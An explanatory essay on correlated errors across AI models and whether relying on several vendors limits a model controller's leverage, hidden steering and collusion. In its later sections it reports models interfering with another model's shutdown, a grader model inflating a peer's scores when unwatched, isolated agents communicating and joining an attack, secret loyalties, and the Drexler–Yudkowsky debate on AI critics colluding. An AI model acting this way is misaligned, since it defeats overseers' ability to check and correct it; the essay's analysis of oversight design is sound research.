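On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, but Mac and Linux computers kept running. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the crashed machines had to be repaired by hand.

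The crashed machines made up less than 1% of all Windows computers. They did so much damage because many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. A regulator who looked only at operating systems would have missed this dependence, because the hub was a security program that ran on Windows.

### Programs written separately still failed together

Some engineers hoped to avoid shared flaws by having separate teams write the same program. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. This works well if the two programs rarely fail on the same input.

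*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

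Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

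The separate programs still offered a lot of protection. The published counts imply that about 16,500 tests caused at least one program to fail, and 92% of those caused only one to fail. A single weak program accounted for about half of all the failures. Knight and Leveson objected to calculating reliability as if the versions failed independently, but they did not conclude that writing several versions is useless.

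### How correlation weakens a second opinion

The chance that two models both fail on the same case is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate the overlap that comes from each model's own errors from the overlap that correlation adds.

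Suppose two models each fail 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.6% of cases, about ten times as often.

The last column of the table shows how many independent models would average out errors as well as five correlated ones do. The formula for spreading purchases over several suppliers also applies here. Five equally weighted models have an index of 0.2, so with a correlation of 0.5 the variance of their average is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 of a single model's. About 1.7 independent models would give the same variance.

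| Correlation between failures | Both models fail | Share of one model's failures on which the other is right | Independent models that five are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 71% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 24% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 1 |

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred models are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. By the same formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

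Even so, if two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model is right on nearly half of the first one's failures. That makes it a useful check, as long as the user doesn't treat agreement between the two as proof.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is the largest comparison of this kind, covering more than 350 models. For each pair of models, Kim, Garg and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

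On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

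The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of all questions on which models fail together. It shows that a user can't rely on two mistaken models to disagree.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On HELM, this agreement rose by about 14 percentage points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one, and the test will record a shared mistake.

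Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. In its simplest form, the measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance. If the results match on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version of the score also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

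Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and this trend also held within individual subjects. But the models all had published results on the Hugging Face leaderboard by early 2025, so the study doesn't cover today's strongest models.

The same study found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. A company that uses its current model to grade possible backups could therefore choose the one most likely to share the current model's mistakes.

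Similar models sometimes make different decisions about people. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions for each. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Rewording the instructions also changed each model's own predictions somewhat.

Kim and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a simulated job market. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. However, firms that ranked everyone perfectly would all interview the same quarter and leave out the other 75%, so the 20% is evidence that the models agree but not that they are wrong.

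### Questions that defeat every model

Most of these studies compare models two at a time. A user with several models also needs to know how often they all fail on the same question, which can't be worked out from the pairwise figures. Suppose models A, B and C answer the same four questions, and each gets two wrong.

| Question | Wrong answers, first case | Wrong answers, second case |
|---|---|---|
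| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both cases, every pair of models shares exactly one mistake, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But in the first case at least one model answers each question correctly, while in the second all three fail on a quarter of the questions.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) directly measured such joint failures across 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models.

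| Task | Models | Questions | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |

For the first mathematics test, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail the same 2.1% of questions. The real figure was about 2.5 times as high, and the gap widened as Chen added AI models to the pool.

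The science result looks much better, but it depends on the question format. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on the same ten. In the multiple-choice version, at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly. With options to choose from, a model can get a question right by guessing. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is about three in ten million.

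The other studies, by Kim et al. and Goel et al., have this problem too, because they mostly used multiple-choice questions. People usually ask AI models for written answers or code, where total failure seems to be more common.

The counts are small, so the true rate for the first mathematics test could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and even zero failures in 130 questions is compatible with a rate of nearly 3%. Grading mistakes can also look like joint failure. Chen found that an early version of the grading program had understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and regraded everything.

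The same data also support keeping several models. On the first mathematics test, the best model got 83.6% of the questions right, but for 94.8% of them, at least one of the 67 models was right. That means about two-thirds of the questions the best model missed were answered correctly by at least one other. The user still has to work out which answer is right, so mixing models often improves accuracy much less than this.

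### Does a different developer help?

Buying from a second developer reduces the overlap, but usually not by much. In regressions by Kim and colleagues, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Chen compared 15 models on a mix of tests and found an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

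Gorbett and colleagues studied what this means for using one model to check another. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. They used the models' written answers and also probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

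The formula for joint failure shows why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce joint acceptance to 6.8%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a weaker one from a different family, at least for catching honest mistakes.

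The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and it varied far more between individual pairs than between families. A company would therefore learn more by testing its own pair of models than by looking at who made them.

Users can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently answer yes only to the false claim. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the data.

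Models from different developers seem to differ more in how they behave than in what they get wrong. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick any word, and 27 answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. When asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 94% of the time. But when a user pressured them, for example by begging for a backdated doctor's note, models from different companies responded differently. Anthropic's tended to name the user's feelings and offer an alternative, while Google's were more likely to cite their own rules.

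Some of these differences matter for safety. Parikh also gave coding agents instructions that contradicted the documentation in front of them. In all six tests, OpenAI's Codex followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction, which Claude Code and Kimi K3 never did. Each test used only one wording, and small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the study. Still, a user who ran both Claude Code and Codex would have had a good chance of noticing the contradiction.

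### Hard questions or similar models?

Two models can fail on the same questions even if they have nothing in common. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and each model has a 50% chance of failing on a hard question, independently of the other, and never fails on an easy one. Each model then fails on 5% of all questions, and both fail on 2.5%. This is almost the same overlap as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, but here it arises entirely because some questions are harder than others.

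In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that earlier studies paid too little attention to question difficulty. They reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with a method psychologists use for exams, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply in most cases. For some pairs of models it became slightly negative, meaning that they agreed less than expected. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

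Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows a weakness in this correction. The method infers a question's difficulty from how many models miss it. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, because the method treated every shared mistake as a sign of a hard question. As they added models from other developers, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. The correction will therefore hide any blind spot that all available models share.

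Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can fully account for any pattern of agreement between models. So there is no single correct number for how similar AI models are, and they can't say which explanation is right for HELM.

When two models fail on the same questions, the cause doesn't change the immediate risk for a user who wants a backup or a second opinion, but it matters more when choosing what to add. If the questions are hard for any system, another AI supplier won't help much, and the user may need a human expert or a direct test of the answer. If the models share a blind spot from their training, a model trained differently could catch what they miss.

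### Why models resemble one another

Shared training data is the most obvious reason different models fail in the same way. Developers train on much of the same public text and code, so a common misconception on the web can end up in many models. Those models can then agree on an answer without providing independent evidence for it.

Most language models also share the same basic design and learn first to predict text and then to follow instructions. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They also tested Mamba models, which have a different internal design, and concluded that changing the design may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse.

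A third cause is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It is a cheap way to pass on a strong model's skills, but the student can pick up the teacher's mistakes too. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A customer who used one of each would have two models with different names and bases but the same teacher.

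Distillation can also pass on traits that no one can see in the training text. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too, although they contained no reference to owls. The preference passed on when both models had the same base, but generally not when their bases differed. Filtering the text would therefore not reliably stop a hidden trait from spreading within a model family. Even with a different base, a model can still learn a bad habit that is visible in its training text.

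Shared training can also create shared security weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this by estimating how many different attacks someone would need to compromise most of a group of models. Ten models that can all be compromised by one attack are a monoculture in this sense, however different they look, while models that each need their own attack have separate weaknesses.

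Researchers found that groups of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus took fewer different attacks to defeat than the models they came from. The figures are estimates, because no one can try every possible attack. In a smaller experiment with 20 programs that recognize handwritten digits, training on one teacher model's labels made the programs easier to defeat as a group, but the success rate of attacks on individual programs barely changed. A buyer who tested each supplier's model separately could therefore miss the growing risk that one attack would work on all of them.

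## Would using several AI models limit the leverage of any one of them?

Using several AI models mainly limits the leverage that any one of them gets from threatening to cut users off. It helps less against hidden steering, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. It can make surveillance worse, because more suppliers see the user's data. All of this assumes that the models don't act together and that none gets far ahead of the rest. People who study advanced AI disagree about both assumptions.

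### What a model's controller can demand

For a company that depends on an AI model,

leverage = V − F + S

where V is the value of the main model, F is the value of the fallback, and S is what the company loses while it switches. This is the gap between access and the outside option from Clayton and colleagues' model, with the cost of switching added.

If the main model is worth 100 a year to the company, the fallback is worth 90 and switching costs nothing, the leverage is 10. Now suppose the main model improves relative to the fallback, and the company reorganizes its work around tasks that only the main model does well. If the fallback is worth only 40 for the reorganized work, the leverage rises to 60. This can happen even if the fallback is as good as ever and the company is earning more than before, because the company would now lose more by switching.

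The next table adds switching time. It shows losses over one year, assuming the company gets no value from AI until it finishes switching.

| Yearly value of the fallback | Leverage with an instant switch | With a one-month switch | With a three-month switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 63 | 70 |
| No fallback | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A company with a good fallback may gain more from switching to it faster than from finding a better one. In the top row, shortening the switch from three months to one lowers leverage from 32.5 to 17.5. Keeping the three-month delay but finding a fallback as good as the main model would lower it only to 25.

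Advance notice also helps, because a company can keep using the old model while it moves its work. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, whereas Fable 5 disappeared within hours of the government's order. A short cut-off does less damage than the table suggests. A company that used Fable 5 for everything and had no fallback would have lost about 5% of a year's value in 19 days. But no user knew on the first day that the cut-off would be so short, and a captor who wants concessions has good reason to keep users guessing.

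### Ten power companies and five vendors

Suppose ten power companies each use AI to balance supply and demand, and the AI is worth 100 a year to each. Five vendors sell suitable models. The table shows what one vendor could do by withdrawing its model, assuming companies with a fallback can switch immediately.

| Arrangement | Companies affected | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten use one vendor, with no fallback | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
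| Two companies use each vendor, with no fallback | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| All ten use one vendor, with a fallback worth 90 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Two companies use each vendor, with a fallback worth 90 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Spreading the companies over five vendors reduces the total loss by four-fifths. But, as in the ten-user network, each company still depends entirely on its own vendor, which can demand up to 100 from it. Keeping all ten companies with one vendor but giving each a good fallback reduces the total loss further.

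A regulator would still have a reason to spread the companies across several AI vendors. Switching takes time in practice, and even an hour's delay could cause a blackout if every company had to switch at once. A power grid might cope with problems at two companies but not at all ten. Spreading the companies out also reduces the extra load on each fallback vendor. If one of five equal vendors withdraws, the other four each take on only a quarter more work.

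### More vendors mean more ways in

Suppose an intruder has an independent 2% chance each year of breaking into each of the five vendors. The chance of at least one break-in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With a single vendor the chance would be 2%, but a break-in would reach all ten companies instead of two.

On average, break-ins affect 0.2 companies a year in both cases. Spreading the companies out replaces a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent incidents. This helps protect a power grid, which can probably survive trouble at two companies, but it makes a secret held by all five vendors less safe, because a single leak reveals it.

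A single company that uses several vendors can choose how the vendors' models share control. In the next table, AI models approve commands to the company's equipment, and an intruder again has a 2% chance of breaking into each vendor.

| Who approves a command | Intruder can read the data | Intruder can push through a harmful command | Intruder can block every command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor's model | 2% | 2% | 2% |
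| Any one of three vendors' models | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| At least two of the three | 5.9% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

Requiring approval from two of three models makes both harmful commands and blockages much less likely, but it reduces privacy because three vendors see the data. A company with very sensitive data might therefore prefer a single open-weight model on its own servers.

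These figures are too optimistic if the vendors share weaknesses. If break-ins at different vendors have a correlation of 0.25, the chance that an intruder controls a particular pair rises from 0.04% to about 0.5%. The blogger prue points out in *AI in Government* (2025) that most advanced models run on Nvidia's chips, so a flaw in the chips' built-in software could affect several vendors at once.

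As a precedent, prue cites the US Department of Defense, which from the 1960s to the 1980s required that at least two separate plants be able to make each of its critical electronic components. A second plant doesn't protect against a mistake in the chip's design, so for AI, prue also recommends buying chips of different designs.

### Catching hidden steering

Comparing two models' answers exposes hidden steering only if the second model isn't steered in the same way. In two incidents from spring 2025 that prue describes, the fault affected only one company's model, so a comparison with another company's model could have exposed it. OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable, which the company linked to training on users' up and down votes. xAI's Grok inserted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects.

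Cross-checking several models fails when they share a tendency. In a wargame study that prue cites, all five language models tested showed some form of escalation. If several governments used such models to interpret an opponent's military drills, the models might all recommend retaliation, and officials could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Even when the models differ, their ordinary disagreements can hide those caused by favoritism in one of them. Suppose a city uses one model to award 10,000 small contracts a year among ten equally good suppliers, and a second model to check the first one's choices. Without any favoritism, the two disagree on 5% of the contracts, or 500, and each supplier wins about 50 of those.

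If someone tampers with the main model to give one supplier ten extra contracts, that supplier wins about 60 disputed contracts. But in roughly half of all years, at least one of ten honestly treated suppliers would win that many by chance. With 50 extra contracts, the favored supplier would win about 100, and an auditor would almost certainly notice. Cross-checking therefore limits how much a careful captor can take but doesn't eliminate it.

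The most serious form of steering would come from an AI that secretly serves someone other than its users. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of such "secret loyalties". According to prue's summary, the paper also describes AI systems loyal to a particular leader, and small groups that gain exclusive access to uniquely powerful AI.

Having several independent suppliers helps most against exclusive access, because a small group would have to control all of them. It also makes a secret loyalty harder to use if other companies' models check the disloyal model's work. But the protection weakens if one model was distilled from another, and it disappears if a leader can order every supplier to build in the same loyalty.

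### Could the models act together?

A fallback protects its users only if it doesn't cooperate with the main model against them. If the two acted together, the company with a fallback worth 90 would in effect have no fallback, and leverage would rise from 10 to 100. If one model checked the other's work, it could also approve answers it should reject.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines collusion in the usual way, as a coordinated deviation from rules or norms by several actors who gain an advantage at others' expense. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among AI systems that answer questions far better than people can. The table summarizes his conditions.

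| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose answers |
| The plan works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plan | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different or opposed goals | Set proposers and critics against each other |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Connect only the parts that need to exchange information |
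| Repeated decisions that others can see | One-time decisions that others can't see | Use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems |
| Every system knows how the others are placed | Systems lack this knowledge | Give each system only the information its task requires |

According to Drexler, most of these choices also make answers better or more reliable, so designers would have reasons to adopt them anyway. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints Drexler's case with comments from 2025, extends the argument from answering questions to carrying out large projects. Some AI systems would propose plans and others would criticize them. People would choose a plan, specialized agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would monitor the agents.

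The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that if 20 AI systems are much smarter than people and would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can make them betray one another. The systems wouldn't need to share goals. Each could predict the others' behavior and choose to cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People couldn't join such a coalition, because they can't predict the AI systems well enough.

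A simple formula shows where the two disagree. Suppose n critics examine a deceptive answer. With probability c they all collude, and otherwise each has an independent chance q of exposing the deception. The chance that it goes unnoticed is

c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ

If each critic has a 30% chance of catching a deception, one critic misses it 70% of the time. Ten critics that don't collude all miss it only 3% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that the critics collude, ten of them miss it 22% of the time, and a thousand would still miss it 20% of the time. Drexler thinks good design can keep the chance of collusion very low, while Yudkowsky expects it to approach 100% as the systems become more capable.

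Both arguments depend on what kind of AI people build. Yudkowsky's argument requires systems to have goals beyond the current task, since a system that cares only about answering one question has nothing to gain from a coalition. It also requires the systems to know enough about one another to predict which will cooperate. Drexler's argument requires designers to keep the systems separate and limit what they know about one another, which is difficult if the systems have learned from much of the internet or work as long-running agents with online access.

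Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. He also accepts that copies of the same model may support each other's deceptions, and advises users to treat the copies as a single source. But a company needs to know whether its own arrangement is safe, and it can't learn that from a claim that safe arrangements exist.

### What happens when AI models set prices

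Researchers have tested part of this dispute by having AI models run competing shops. Sellers can collude without communicating if each keeps its price high and expects the others to do the same. Pricing also meets several of Drexler's conditions for collusion, because sellers set prices repeatedly and can usually see what their rivals charge.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets with four sellers. If all four charge the price that maximizes their joint profit, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller that undercuts the others can earn 0.34 for one round, but if everyone then returns to competitive prices, it earns only 0.08 in each later round. Keeping the joint price is worthwhile if the seller values the next round's profit at least (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.34 − 0.08) = 54% as much as the current one's. It is never worthwhile in a single round, which is why Drexler prefers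 one-time decisions.

In the experiment, inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek competed for 200 rounds without communicating, each with instructions to maximize long-run profit. In markets where all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above the most profitable level.

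Mixing the models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

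In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in other ways. Their main experiments used only models based on DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximize long-term profit, while "short-sighted" ones focused on immediate profit.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
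| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Different goals and unequal information weakened collusion considerably, as Drexler would predict. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers eventually broke up collusion, but three sellers charged more than two did.

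A company that wants independent checks should therefore buy its models from different developers and also give them different tasks and information. The experiments are weaker evidence about more dangerous kinds of collusion, because the sellers were following their instructions and none of them had to deceive the people they worked for.

### When models protect or help one another

Some evidence comes closer to deception. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, acted to protect another AI model, for instance by interfering with its shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported that, in some cases, a model assigned to grade another inflated the other's scores when it believed no one was watching. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research,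 told Fortune that the instructions hadn't mentioned protecting other models.

This challenges Drexler's expectation that critics will expose one another. A critic can fail without a secret agreement if it tends to be lenient toward other AI systems. But protecting another model is very different from planning with it, and designers might reduce the leniency by not telling the critic whose work it is judging.

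The largest known case of AI agents working together against their instructions involved models from a single developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were instances of one research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the case provides little evidence on whether models from competing developers would do the same.

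It does count against relying on isolation, which is one of Drexler's main safeguards. It also shows why an independent checker matters. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. METR acknowledges that the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. A model from another developer might have had its own blind spots, but it would not have been reviewing the actions of its own copies.

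### If one model pulls far ahead

Using several suppliers also offers little protection if one becomes vastly better than the rest. The effect of a lead depends on both its length and how fast AI improves. If the value of the best model doubles every d months and the fallback is m months behind, the fallback is worth 2^(−m/d) times as much as the best model. The table shows the resulting leverage as a share of the best model's value, excluding switching costs.

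| Time for the best model's value to double | Fallback three months behind | Fallback six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16% | 29% |
| 6 months | 29% | 50% |
| 3 months | 50% | 75% |
| 1 month | 88% | 98% |

A fallback model that is six months behind is a reasonable substitute when AI progress is slow, but almost worthless when progress is extremely fast. Open-weight models have recently lagged by about three to seven months on most measures, and the same lag would leave users with much less protection if progress sped up sharply.

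The table is based on the assumption that users always benefit from a better model. A better model may not help with simple work such as sorting invoices, and if it doesn't, the leader gains no leverage over that work. The danger is greatest in contests such as cybersecurity, where a user needs to keep up with an opponent who may have the best model.

The lead lasts only if the leader also improves faster than others can catch up. Competitors can hire its staff, study its published work or train on its model's answers. But a developer that keeps its best model to itself is harder to imitate, and it could use that model to build the next one. At some point its power might no longer depend on customers. If its model could break into or disable competitors' computers, users would lose their fallbacks, whatever contracts they had signed.

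Yudkowsky made a version of this argument to Drexler. He accepted that people might keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating, but asked how those systems could stop a much stronger one built six months later. Drexler answered that people could use the weaker systems to prepare defenses in advance, for instance by having some plan attacks while others looked for ways to stop them. He added that defenders could control far more physical resources than a newcomer.

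This answer is plausible for threats that people can foresee, such as attacks on known weaknesses in software. It is less convincing for threats that only the stronger system could think of. It also depends on governments and companies paying for defenses before they have seen the danger, and building them in time.

### Would more suppliers make developers race?

Several competing developers can also create risks that a single one would not. *Collective Action Problems*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, warns that actors who each behave rationally can together produce an outcome none of them wants, and concludes that making each AI system reliable is not enough.

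Suppose two developers can either test a new model for six months or release it now. If both test, each earns 10. If only one tests, it earns 4 while its competitor earns 12. If both release now, each earns 6, because accidents drive customers away. Each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 6 instead of 10.

Making it easy to switch models protects users from a cut-off, but it might also push developers to take more risks. If customers can move to a newly released model within a day, a developer that tests for six months may lose more of them than it would if switching were hard.

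But the race comes from competition between developers, and it can begin with only two. A company that adds a second existing supplier doesn't create another developer, though over time such purchases may keep more developers in business. Customers can also weaken the race by refusing to buy models that haven't passed certain tests, so that releasing early, in the example, would earn nothing. A law that applied to every developer could have the same effect without requiring customers to organize.

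The number of developers matters most for harms that reach people who never chose a supplier. If each of five developers had an independent 2% chance of releasing a model that helped someone cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one doing so would be 9.6%, the same as for break-ins. But a break-in at one vendor reaches only that vendor's customers, while such a catastrophe could harm everyone, including people with excellent fallbacks.
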